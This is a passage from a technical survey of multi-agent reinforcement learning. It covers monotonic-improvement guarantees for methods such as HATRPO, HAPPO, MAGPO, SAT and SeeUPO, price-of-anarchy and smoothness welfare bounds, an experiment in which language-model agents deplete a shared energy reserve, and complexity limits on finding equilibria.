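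The bound is very conservative. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of at most 1, C is 39,600. Even a KL divergence of 0.01 then gives a penalty of 396, which is more than the largest possible L_m. An agent that followed the formula would hardly change its policy. Kuba and colleagues therefore use two approximations. HATRPO (heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation) drops the penalty and limits the average KL divergence over the visited states. HAPPO replaces this limit with PPO's clipping.

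Kuba, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning*, later gave HATRPO and HAPPO a better justification. In their template, each agent in turn maximises its expected advantage minus a "drift" term, over a permitted set of policies around its current one. The drift can be any non-negative penalty that is zero and flat at the current policy. HATRPO has no drift and permits every policy within its KL limit. HAPPO permits all policies, and its clipping acts as the drift. For every method of this form, the return never falls and converges to that of some Nash equilibrium. The constant C is no longer needed, so the theorem covers steps of ordinary size. They write that any such method "solves the cooperative MARL problem", but this is true only if any Nash equilibrium counts as a solution.

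### A central guide that the agents can imitate

Li and colleagues object that updating agents in turn prevents parallel training and parameter sharing, although Zhong and colleagues examined the extra computing time and concluded that it need not be a concern. Li and colleagues propose MAGPO, which is meant to provide the same guarantee with simultaneous updates. During training, a central "guider" chooses the agents' actions one after another, basing each choice on the previous ones, and the agents' separate policies learn to imitate it.

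Imitating the guider is not always enough. In the game where three numbers must add up to 10, the guider might pick 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, 3 for the second, and whatever is missing for the third. This always works. Separate agents that copy these probabilities succeed only half the time, because the third agent's choice no longer depends on the first's. MAGPO therefore resets the guider to the agents' current joint policy after every round, so that it never moves far from what they can do when choosing separately.

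The proof is short. Starting from the agents' joint policy πₖ, the guider multiplies the probability of each joint action by e^(ηQ), where Q is that action's value and η is the learning rate, and rescales the results. The agents then choose the product policy π with the smallest KL divergence from this target. Written out, that is the same as maximising

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

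Keeping πₖ is always an option and gives zero divergence, so the chosen policy must have at least as high an expected Q as πₖ in every state. The return therefore never falls.

The theorem does not guarantee that learning reaches the best outcome. In the two-action game, an exact search over all product policies with η = 5 would take a pair that plays b 90 per cent of the time almost straight to (a,a). But the program changes its networks gradually, and a pair that moves in small steps would go to (b,b) instead.

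Li and colleagues tested MAGPO on 43 tasks from six groups, including simulated warehouses, with ten training runs per task. It beat every other method with decentralised execution on 32 tasks. On 20 tasks it also beat the methods that keep a central controller during execution. But their program departs from the theorem where MAGPO resembles HAPPO. Part of the agents' training signal comes directly from the reward, and the guarantee holds only if the agents apply this part one at a time. Li and colleagues saw no benefit from doing so and used MAPPO's simultaneous, shared updates instead.

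### From theorem to program

That choice is one of several ways the programs differ from the methods the proofs cover. The theorems for HATRPO, HAPPO and MAGPO assume that agents know the exact advantage or value of every joint action in every state. The programs estimate these quantities from sampled runs, so an agent may take a harmful step that looked good by chance.

In HATRPO and HAPPO, the noise also grows from one agent's update to the next. Each agent reweights the old data to account for its predecessors' updates, which avoids collecting new data. The weight has one factor for each predecessor, equal to the probability of that predecessor's recorded action after its update divided by the probability before. The tenth agent's weight is therefore a product of nine factors. If each is between 0.8 and 1.2, the product can be anywhere from 0.13 to 5.2.

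The limit on step size has loosened twice. The original bound uses the largest KL divergence in *any* state, which nobody can compute for a large problem. HATRPO instead limits the average divergence, for example to 0.01. That limit allows a divergence of 10 in a state that the agents visit once in a thousand steps, which is nearly a complete change of behavior there. Clipping is looser still. Kuba and colleagues cite work showing that PPO bounds neither the KL divergence nor the probability ratios that it clips. Clipping removes the reward for moving the ratios further, but the network can still move them while it learns about other states. The mirror-learning theorem allows both kinds of limit, so the loosening matters less than it first seems.

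Neural networks are a bigger problem for that theorem. It requires each agent's update to be harmless in every state, but the agent maximises only an average over states. With a table, maximising the average also prevents harm in each state, because the agent can undo a bad change in one state without changing the others. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update that improves the agent's behaviour in busy aisles may worsen it in quiet ones. The proof also assumes that each agent finds the exact maximum, while the programs take only a few gradient steps.

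Finally, the proofs assume that every agent observes the full state. Zhong and colleagues say they assume this to keep the theory tractable. In their programs, each agent either uses a network with memory or acts on its current observation alone. As in the hidden-state game described earlier, learning with such policies can stop at a point that isn't even an equilibrium.

It is unclear how much the guarantees contribute to the good results, and the evidence is mixed on whether staying closer to the theorem helps. Kuba and colleagues tested their methods on simulated robots in which each body part is a separate agent. HATRPO beat HAPPO on almost all tasks, and they believe this is because its KL limit is closer to the theorem. But in Zhong and colleagues' larger comparison on six benchmarks, HAPPO was one of the two best methods in the family. On the StarCraft maps in the 2021 paper, HATRPO,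 HAPPO and MAPPO all won every battle. The advantage over MAPPO appears mainly when the agents differ from each other. In those cases the methods with a theorem also have separate policies, which may explain part of the advantage.

### Teams of language models

*SAT* (sequential agent tuning; Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends these proofs to language models. It trains a team of three small models without a coordinator. As in HATRPO, it updates the models one at a time and evaluates each model's changes against the already updated versions of its partners. It limits the KL divergence of each update to δ.

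The paper's title contains the phrase "monotonic improvement guarantees". Its theorem puts a lower bound on the change in the team's return. The bound is an expected gain minus penalties for the shift in which states the team visits, the bias of the advantage estimates, and the limited number of samples. It guarantees an improvement only if the gain exceeds the sum of these penalties.

The first penalty alone makes that impossible in most cases. For one agent's update, another theorem in the paper limits the possible gain, and the two quantities are

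$$\text{gain}\le\frac{A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2\delta},\qquad \text{penalty}=\frac{2\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

Here A_max is the largest possible advantage. Dividing the penalty by the largest possible gain leaves γ/(1 − γ), so the penalty is at least as large as any possible gain whenever γ is 1/2 or more. With γ = 0.99, it is 99 times the largest gain. Smaller steps don't help, because the gain and the penalty both shrink with the square root of δ. In Kuba and colleagues' bound, by contrast, the penalty shrinks in proportion to the divergence itself, so a small enough step can have a guaranteed gain. For the discount factors people normally use, SAT's theorem limits how much harm a round of updates can do but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

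SAT's program also departs from the proof by enforcing the KL limit for most states instead of all, and by reusing data from before the first update. The measured results are better than the bound would suggest. In tests where they replaced some of the models, Xie and colleagues report violations of monotonic improvement at rates between 2.5 and 4.7 per cent in the first stage of training.

The paper gives conflicting figures for its headline result, that a team of three 4-billion-parameter models beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. In the main table, the team scores 86.3 per cent on the 2024 problems and 76.7 per cent on the 2025 problems, against 81.4 and 72.9 for the larger model. In the text, the same team scores 70.3 and 63.4, and only these lower figures match the starting score in the paper's upgrade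 tests. If the lower figures are right, the team lost to the larger model but still did far better than a single 8-billion-parameter model trained with a standard method, which scored 39.1 and 27.9.

Xie and colleagues also argue that developers can swap in a stronger model without retraining the others, as long as the new model starts close to the one it replaces. Replacing two of the three models with larger, 8-billion-parameter models from the same family raised the team's average score from 56.5 to 66.9. Replacing one with Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, lowered it to 55.9.

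### One model as its own team

In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) apply the multi-agent theory to a single language model that uses tools over several turns, treating each turn as a separate agent. All turns share the final reward, and each depends on the task and the model's responses so far. After every batch of attempts, the method updates the turns one at a time, from last to first.

Hu and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee than HATRPO's, that the return never falls and that it converges to the best achievable value. This is possible because agents that choose later know what earlier agents did, as in Ye and colleagues' procedure, where agents choose in turn during training. The policy for the last turn is learned first, so the first agent can compare its options against a second agent that already responds well to each of them. Robots that have to act simultaneously don't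 have this advantage.

An important step of this argument does not hold for the program. The proof requires each turn to have its own policy, so that turn 2 stays optimal while turn 1 changes. In practice, all turns share one network, so an update for turn 1 also changes how the model behaves in turn 2. The theory also describes the history by the model's responses alone, which is enough only if the tools reply predictably.

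Hu and colleagues use the same theory to check the standard methods for training language models. Several of these do without a critic. They sample a group of attempts at the same task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. Every step of an attempt then gets the same advantage, which misjudges later steps. Suppose the model succeeds on 40 per cent of attempts, but on 90 per cent of those in which the first turn goes well. When an attempt with a good first turn succeeds, its second turn should get an advantage of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, but the group method assigns it 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

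Such errors cancel out on average without clipping or discounting, but PPO's clipping prevents this, and the guarantee of monotonic improvement fails for tasks with several turns. GRPO, one of the most widely used methods, also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. Hu and colleagues show that this breaks the guarantee even for a single turn, because the scaling differs from task to task. SAT divides by the spread in the same way, but its bound doesn't include this step. SeeUPO divides by the spread of the whole batch, which doesn't break the guarantee because it is the same for every task.

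Hu and colleagues trained two models with 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks through simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, which tests whether a model calls the right functions. Each attempt could take up to ten steps. The table shows the success rate averaged over four attempts per task and over both benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
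|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 30.2% |
| PPO | 42.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 37.4% | 39.3% |
| SeeUPO | 53.1% | 60.8% |

SeeUPO did best by a wide margin. With Qwen2.5 on AppWorld, GRPO and GSPO collapsed during training, while SeeUPO remained stable. Updating the turns in reverse also worked better than other orders, as the proof suggests. The other results fit the theory less well. GRPO beat PPO on Qwen3, even though Hu and colleagues' analysis shows that PPO keeps its guarantee over several turns if its critic is perfect and that GRPO has none. Real critics are never perfect, so errors in a method's estimates can outweigh the benefit of its guarantee.

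In all these theorems, "improvement" means that an update raises the expected task reward. For SeeUPO, that reward is success at the user's task, as judged by a program. The results tables instead compare a method with its rivals or with the untrained model after a fixed amount of training. A method can therefore rank first even if its return fell many times during training, and a return that never falls doesn't guarantee a high rank.

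| Method | Proved property | Main assumption | Does practice meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, QMIX | Separate choices maximise the estimated joint value | The true joint value has an additive or monotone form | Not in general |
| QPLEX | The same, for any table of joint values | Training finds the right private scores | Not always, as it can get stuck |
| MAPPO | No multi-agent guarantee | None | Not applicable |
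| HATRPO, HAPPO | The return never falls and converges to that of a Nash equilibrium | Exact advantages, exact maximisation, a table of policies, full observation | No |
| MAGPO | The return never falls | Exact values, a table of policies, full observation | No, and agents update from rewards simultaneously |
| SAT | A limit on how far the return can fall, with a certified gain possible only if γ is below 1/2 | A KL limit in every state | Only in most states, and γ is usually near 1 |
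| SeeUPO | The return never falls and reaches the best value | A separate policy for each turn | No, all turns share one network |

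## If agents have different goals, how much welfare can be guaranteed?

The guarantees for cooperative training methods assume a shared reward. When agents have different goals, each agent's learning can work as intended and still leave all of them worse off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

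Welfare is 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. Two agents that choose at random average 4.5. Now let them learn by following the slope of their own returns. If agent 1 cooperates with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, then

$$U_1=1-p+4q-pq,\qquad \frac{\partial U_1}{\partial p}=-(1+q).$$

The slope is negative whatever agent 2 does, so agent 1 cooperates less and less, as does agent 2. Welfare is 2 + 3p + 3q − 2pq, which falls whenever either probability falls. Each learning step therefore lowers welfare until both agents always defect and welfare is 2, less than half of what it was when they acted at random.

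The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues applies here because the game has a potential, which is 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. The agents converge to the maximum of this potential, mutual defection, which has the lowest welfare. No-regret learning also leads to mutual defection. Defecting earns more against either action, so an agent that keeps cooperating builds up regret, and mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The content-or-discontent rule described earlier would reach cooperation, but an agent could exploit it by supplying false rewards.

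Better methods for finding equilibria don't guarantee more welfare either. *NePPO* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar et al., 2026) points out that existing algorithms provably reach Nash equilibria only in restricted classes of games, such as fully cooperative ones. For other games, it learns an approximate potential function and has the agents maximise it together. Its theorem limits how much an agent could still gain by deviating, but not how low welfare could fall. In the dilemma, an exact potential exists and is highest when both agents defect, so a perfect run of the method would have them both defect.

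### The price of anarchy

A welfare guarantee has to limit how bad equilibria can get. The price of anarchy is the welfare of the worst equilibrium divided by the best achievable welfare. In the dilemma, it is 2/6, or 1/3. In the corridor, the best achievable welfare is 12, when the two robots keep to the side and earn 6 each. The worst Nash equilibrium there has a welfare of 9, so the price of anarchy is 3/4.

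Garrido-Merchán recommends computing this number before blaming the training method. If independent learners in the corridor end up with 75 per cent of the best welfare, the algorithm may be working correctly, and more training won't raise that figure. A better equilibrium would help only a little, because the best Nash equilibrium in the corridor reaches 78 per cent. In larger games, finding the best equilibrium can also be computationally intractable.

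A welfare bound for Nash equilibria is useful only if the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. The two robots that cycled through the corridor without regret had an average welfare of 7.2, or 60 per cent of the best possible, well below the Nash figure of 75 per cent. A guarantee for independent learners must also cover coarse correlated equilibria.

### A condition that covers no-regret learners

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, found a condition that gives such a bound. Write uᵢ(a) for agent i's payoff from the joint action a, and W(a) for the sum of all payoffs. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every two joint actions a and a*,

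$$\sum_i u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\ \ge\ \lambda\,W(a^*)-\mu\,W(a).$$

Suppose the agents currently play a, and a* is the best joint action. The left-hand side adds up the payoffs each agent would get by switching to its part of a* while the others keep playing their parts of a. The condition guarantees that if a* is much better than a, at least some agents would do well by switching alone.

The welfare bound follows in a few lines. Let σ be any coarse correlated equilibrium. No agent gains by leaving σ for a fixed action, and its part of a* is a fixed action, so

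$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[W(a)]=\sum_i\mathbb{E}_\sigma[u_i(a)]\ \ge\ \sum_i\mathbb{E}_\sigma[u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})]\ \ge\ \lambda\,W(a^*)-\mu\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma[W(a)].$$

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1 + μ, which must be positive, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\sigma[W(a)]\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,W(a^*).$$

The same bound holds for Nash equilibria, which are a special case. The proof uses the equilibrium property only once per agent, to compare that agent's current play with its part of a*. It does not require the agents' play to have converged.

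Real learners have some regret left after any finite number of rounds. Each agent's total payoff can then fall short of what its part of a* would have earned by at most its regret. Carrying this through the same steps gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}W(a^t)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,W(a^*)-\frac{1}{1+\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\mathrm{Reg}_i(T).$$

*Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) uses a bound of this kind to show that lower regret means higher guaranteed welfare. The second term vanishes if every agent has no regret in the long run. Unlike most of the cooperative theorems, the bound doesn't require the agents to use the same learning rule.

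In the dilemma, mutual defection sets the tightest constraint. An agent that cooperates alone gets 0, so the left-hand side is 0 and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 6λ − 2μ, or μ ≥ 3λ. With μ = 3λ, the other joint actions satisfy the condition too, and the guaranteed fraction is λ/(1 + 3λ). This is 1/4 for λ = 1 and approaches 1/3 as λ grows, which matches the true figure of 2 out of 6. But the guarantee is worthless, because every joint action in the dilemma has a welfare of at least 2, so even agents that had learned nothing would satisfy it.

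The corridor gives a more informative result. Roughgarden notes that the condition needs to hold only for one best joint action a*, which here has both robots keep to the side. The three kinds of current play give three constraints:

- If both keep to the side, 12 ≥ 12λ − 12μ.
- If one is in the middle, 2 + 6 ≥ 12λ − 9μ.
- If both are in the middle, 2 + 2 ≥ 12λ.

The best choice is λ = 1/3 and μ = −4/9, which gives a fraction of 3/5. The guaranteed welfare is therefore 7.2, which is what the two no-regret robots earned by cycling, so no better guarantee for no-regret learners is possible in this game. If each robot still had an average regret of 0.1 per meeting, the guarantee would fall to 6.84. Even 7.2 is less than two robots get by tossing coins, so guaranteeing a fraction of the best welfare doesn't ensure that learning improves on the starting point.

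### Games in which half is guaranteed

The dilemma is so bad because an agent that switches from cooperating to defecting against a cooperator gains 2 but makes its partner lose 3. Stronger guarantees are possible in games where agents can take credit from each other but can't destroy value.

Roughgarden's example is the class of valid utility games, which Vetta introduced in 2002. Each agent picks a set of things to do, such as places to build a shop or roads to watch, and welfare depends on everything the agents do together. The half bound needs four properties:

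- An additional activity never lowers welfare.
- It adds less the more the agents are already doing.
- Each agent's payoff is at least what its own activities add to welfare.
- The payoffs sum to no more than welfare.

These games are smooth with λ = μ = 1. An agent that switches to its part of the best plan earns at least what that part adds to the others' current activities. Because of diminishing returns, this is at least as much as the part would add if the agents' parts of the best plan were added one at a time to everyone's current activities. The agents' payoffs from switching therefore sum to at least the welfare of the current activities and the best plan combined, minus current welfare. That combination is worth at least as much as the best plan alone, so the sum is at least W(a*) − W(a). It follows that every coarse correlated equilibrium has at least half of the best welfare.

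The guarantee is still half of the best possible return, and the agents can end up with barely more than that. In the earlier example, two drones collect 1.01 out of a possible 2.01 because the first to plan takes the only road the other can watch, although both are trying to raise the team's return. The same thing happens if each drone pursues only its own credit and the first drone gets all of it whenever both watch the same road.

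Roughgarden gives the same constants for auctions that sell several goods separately to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, if extra goods are worth less the more a bidder already has and nobody bids more than the goods are worth to them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that a game about choosing between ranking algorithms is also (1,1)-smooth if the rankings meet a consistency condition. For traffic and similar congestion problems, the bound is on total delay instead of total payoff. If the delay on each road rises linearly with the number of drivers, the total is at most 2.5 times the minimum. Some networks reach that ratio, and Roughgarden proves that smoothness always gives the best possible worst-case bound for congestion games.

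Garrido-Merchán suggests checking once, before deployment, whether a game is smooth, and then running independent no-regret learners and relying on the bound. That is feasible for the corridor, which has four joint actions. A hundred warehouse robots have too many joint actions to check one by one, so the designer needs a structural argument such as diminishing returns. If the payoffs later change, someone has to check the argument again.

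The bound also depends on adding the payoffs of agents with different goals as if they were in the same unit. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) argue in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* that this needs justification. Multiplying one agent's payoffs in the dilemma by ten doesn't change how either agent behaves. But the highest welfare is now 50, when only that agent defects, and mutual defection gives 11, so the price of anarchy falls from 1/3 to 0.22. Shilov and colleagues instead multiply the agents' payoffs together, which corresponds to a measure called Nash welfare. In the dilemma, the product is 9 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and the ratio stays at 1/9 if one agent's payoffs are rescaled. They prove bounds for this measure that also cover coarse correlated equilibria.

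### Games with many states

So far each game has had a single state. In a Markov game, the proof still works if policies replace actions and expected returns replace payoffs. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, define smoothness for Markov games in this way. With constants α and β instead of λ and μ, they require that

$$\sum_i U_i(\pi_i^*,\pi_{-i})\ \ge\ \alpha\,W(\pi^*)-\beta\,W(\pi)$$

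from every starting state and for every two product policies. Any Nash equilibrium then has at least α/(1 + β) of the best welfare. If each agent gets only a share 1 − ε of what its best response would earn, the fraction is (1 − ε)α/(1 + (1 − ε)β). With α = β = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 47 per cent instead of 50.

They also prove a bound for a learning process in Markov potential games. In each round, every agent works out a nearly best response to the others' current policies, but only the agent with the largest gain adopts its new policy. Subtracting W(π) from both sides of the smoothness condition shows that the agents' possible gains from switching alone add up to at least

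$$\alpha\,W(\pi^*)-(1+\beta)\,W(\pi).$$

If welfare is low, this sum is large, so the agent that switches gains a lot and the potential rises sharply. Since the potential has a maximum, this can't happen often. For example, suppose α = β = 1, best responses are exact, and the potential can grow at most tenfold from its starting value. Then welfare can be below 45 per cent of the best in at most 24 rounds with two agents, and in at most about 1,150 rounds with 100 agents.

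This result doesn't cover independent learners, because someone has to compare the agents' gains and decide who may switch. It also assumes exact calculations, and a potential that is always positive and never exceeds welfare. The prisoner's dilemma can't meet both conditions on the potential. Its potential is 3 higher at mutual defection than at mutual cooperation, so if it is always positive, it must be above 3 at mutual defection, where welfare is only 2. Adding a constant to every reward would fix this, but the guaranteed fraction would then apply to welfare under the new rewards, not the original ones.

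Chen, Zhang and Doan tested their method with two, three and five agents that share a reward. Welfare was highest when all agents updated at once using a rescaled gradient, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The journal version, *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), reports that updating one agent at a time significantly improves cooperation in classic and more complex games. It describes its guarantees as the first of their kind for policy-gradient methods that update this way.

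Checking whether a game is smooth in this sense is harder, because the condition involves the long-run returns of every joint policy. The 2022 paper also gives two conditions, one on rewards and one on transitions, that together are sufficient for smoothness. In the dilemma, the reward condition holds only with a constant of zero, which guarantees nothing. The transition condition must hold for every possible set of rewards, including negative ones. Taken literally, it can do so only if the agents' actions don't affect the next state.

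### When agents don't affect each other's movements

*Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids long-run returns by restricting the game. Each agent has its own local state, such as its position. Only the agent's own actions change that state, and it chooses them based on that state alone. Rewards can still depend on what every agent does, as when two drones watch the same road.

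In these games, it is enough to check the rewards at each time step. The check resembles Roughgarden's, but each agent switches both its action and its local state to those of the best plan. If the same λ and μ satisfy this check at every step, every Nash equilibrium has at least λ/(1 + μ) of the best welfare that such local policies can achieve. If the agents' possible gains from deviating add up to ε, welfare is at most ε/(1 + μ) below this bound.

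The proof works because one agent's change of plan doesn't affect the others' movements. When drone 1 switches to its part of the best plan, the distribution of positions combines its new route with the other drones' old routes, so the inequality for a single step can be averaged over the whole run. If the drones could block each other, a change by one would alter where the others went, and this part of the proof would fail.

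Even in these restricted games, knowing the price of anarchy at each step is not enough to determine how much welfare can be guaranteed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show this with an example in which two agents each choose A or B once and then share rewards at two later steps.

| Choices | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One A, one B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
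| Both B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Treated as separate games, the first step has a price of anarchy of 1/2 and the second has a price of anarchy of 1. But the whole game has an equilibrium in which each agent picks A with probability 3/4, and the shared reward then averages 1.75 out of 4. That ratio is 7/16, which is lower than the price of anarchy of either step. The smoothness condition does give a valid bound for the whole game. Both steps satisfy it with λ = μ = 1/2, so the theorem guarantees 1/3, which is below the true 7/16.

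The theorem covers equilibria and approximate equilibria, but its proof uses the equilibrium property only to compare each agent's policy with its part of the best plan. Low regret against fixed local policies would be enough for that comparison. Each agent in such a game also faces fixed transitions with changing rewards, and no-regret rules exist for that problem. A welfare guarantee that can be checked step by step is therefore achievable for independent learners with decoupled movements.

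For potential games of this kind, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also give a learning method that uses only local information and reaches an approximate equilibrium from a finite number of samples. Their bound on that number grows with the fourth power of the number of agents and the seventh power of the length of the game. Once the allowed error is small, halving it multiplies the bound by about sixteen.

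### What is still open

Most shared environments are not decoupled. Warehouse robots block each other, and one driver's route slows down the rest. For such games, no known condition meets all of the following requirements:

- A designer can check it one state at a time, without computing long-run returns.
- It allows every agent's actions to influence the shared state.
- It implies that independent learners achieve a stated fraction of the best long-run welfare.

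A condition on the rewards alone can't be enough. Suppose two agents play the dilemma in a starting state, but their choices determine which of four further states comes next instead of giving them rewards directly. These states give rewards of 3 and 3, 0 and 5, 5 and 0, or 1 and 1, whatever the agents do there, and then the game ends. No action affects anyone's reward within any single state, so the price of anarchy in each state is 1, the best possible value. In the whole game it is 1/3, and it drops to 1/300 if the last state gives each agent 0.01 instead of 1. Any workable condition therefore has to limit how much the agents can hurt each other by influencing which state comes next.

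Garrido-Merchán's monograph, dated 10 November 2026, lists the problem as open. It is not known whether conditions on single states can be combined into a bound on discounted welfare, or how much of the guaranteed fraction would be lost in combining them.

The closest recent attempt at a welfare guarantee is *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that adjust both their stated opinions and their social ties. Under its theorem, two agents that follow a form of gradient learning in a general Markov game either pass through an approximate Nash equilibrium or achieve average welfare of at least α/(1 + β) times the optimum.

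This theorem doesn't settle the question. The paper never defines α and β, so they can't be checked in each state. The welfare alternative requires the agents' total regret to be negative, but the theorem assumes that it never is, so only the equilibrium alternative remains. The bound on that alternative's error doesn't shrink with longer training, because it includes a term proportional to ε divided by the learning rate, and under the theorem the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as ε.

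One difficulty is that the proof for smooth games requires each agent to have low regret against whole policies. In general Markov games, independent learners may be unable to achieve this with a feasible amount of computation. However, when smoothness guarantees full efficiency, a family of no-regret rules can approach Nash equilibria, according to *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023).

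### Language models and a shared energy reserve

Shared resources are a typical case that the theorems don't cover, because what one agent takes now changes how much is left for everyone later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how language-model agents handle a shared resource. They cite an earlier test, GovSim, in which most groups of such agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. Their experiment measures the level of scarcity at which such failures begin and tests whether the agents could have avoided them.

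Four copies of the same model play households that produce electricity by day and need it at night. Each round, every household has a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day and a demand of 10 kWh at night, so the four together are 11 kWh short. They can draw on a shared reserve that holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30. The reserve renews itself fastest when half full and not at all when empty, and heavy use reduces its capacity.

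In each round, every agent decides how much of its surplus to store privately, how much to give to the reserve, how much demand to switch off, and how much to request from the reserve. The grid supplies any electricity an agent still lacks, but the agents are told to avoid using it. They are also told to keep their own electricity service going for as long as the run lasts. They are informed that heavy use of the reserve can reduce its future capacity for everyone, but they aren't asked to cooperate. They can't communicate, and they don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

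The main comparison varies only how fast the reserve renews. The table shows the "reserve gap", which is how far the reserve was below the level at which it renews fastest. The gap is given as a fraction of that level and averaged over each run, and each figure is the mean of ten runs.

| Fastest possible renewal, against a need of 11 kWh per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
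|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could renew fast enough to meet demand, and overdrew it when it couldn't. With the slowest renewal, 29 of the 30 runs ended with a practically empty reserve. The households then needed 17 to 40 kWh from the grid on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 6.5 kWh when renewal just matched demand. More than 90 per cent of this grid use came in the second half of the run.

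Telling the models to reason more helped only Gemini. When the reserve renewed most slowly, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while the changes for GPT and Grok were small and could easily have been due to chance. Faster renewal didn't help when demand rose along with it, and the gaps in that test were between 0.63 and 0.72.

To test whether the agents could have done better, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise their total service. In the second, each household maximises only its own. When the next round counts 95 per cent as much as the current one, the reserve stays at or above the level where it renews fastest in all four conditions under both benchmarks. When the next round counts only 90 per cent as much, the selfish households drain the reserve under scarcity, with gaps of 0.356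 and 0.582, close to those of the real agents. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result, since patient selfish households would have preserved the reserve.

This matters for welfare guarantees because a bound on the worst equilibrium applies only to agents near an equilibrium or with low regret. The language models learned between rounds only from what they saw in the current state, and nothing ensured they would have low regret. The benchmarks are rough, however. They include only policies that contribute, switch off and request fixed fractions, and the selfish benchmark is an approximate equilibrium found by search, so worse equilibria may exist.

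The experiment also measures the state of the reserve more directly than the households' welfare. To preserve the reserve with the slowest renewal, the households would have had to do without at least 1.83 kWh per round, or 44 kWh over the 24 rounds. The benchmarks count a kWh switched off as half as bad as a kWh from the grid, so this is equivalent to 22 kWh of grid use. GPT's households used only 16.8 kWh from the grid, though they may also have switched off some demand. Draining the reserve may therefore have reduced their welfare little or not at all during the run. The main loss would come later, when the reserve was empty and no longer renewed itself, leaving them 11 kWh short in every round.

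## Which guarantees does computational complexity rule out?

A bound on the welfare of equilibria helps only if the agents can reach an equilibrium in a reasonable time. For several of the guarantees discussed so far, complexity theorists have shown that no algorithm can efficiently find the equilibrium they rely on in every game. Most of these results assume that certain well-studied problems have no efficient algorithm.

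An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. If the time grows with the cube of the input size, a problem twice as large takes eight times as long. If it grows exponentially, adding one robot or time step can double the running time.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if they seem hard to find. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

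PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In its defining problem, you start at one end of a path in an enormous set of separate paths without junctions, and you have to find another end. You can look up the next and previous point from wherever you are. Your path must have another end, but walking there could take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would also find such ends efficiently. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with a single state is PPAD-hard.

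NEXP is a much larger class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long even to write down and check. A problem is NEXP-complete if it belongs to NEXP and is as hard as anything in it.

NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP, and PPAD-hard problems have none unless P = PPAD, where P is the class of problems that have efficient algorithms. Most researchers believe that P differs from both classes, but nobody had proved either claim by early December 2026. NEXP-hard problems have no efficient algorithm regardless, because mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems outside P.

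### A shared reward and private sensors

The largest obstacle applies even to agents with no conflict of interest. If all the warehouse robots share a reward, a central computer that sees everything and directs them can find the best joint policy in time polynomial in the number of states and joint actions. In a Dec-POMDP, each robot instead acts on its own sensor readings. Garrido-Merchán lists finding the best joint policy in this case as NEXP-hard for two or more agents, and as NEXP-complete if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. The result, which goes back to Bernstein and others in 2002, holds even if the robots' combined readings would reveal the exact state. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always decide whether some joint policy reaches a given value.

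So no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best joint policy in every Dec-POMDP. For algorithms that use random numbers, as most learning rules do, this is again widely assumed but not proven.

A robot that gets one of two readings before each of ten moves can have 2,046 different histories of readings. If it chooses between two actions after each history, it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, or more than 10⁶¹⁵. A robot working alone can still work out the best move for each history separately. Two robots working together can't, because what robot A should do after its own readings depends on what robot B would do after each set of readings B might have had, and B's best choices depend on A's in the same way.

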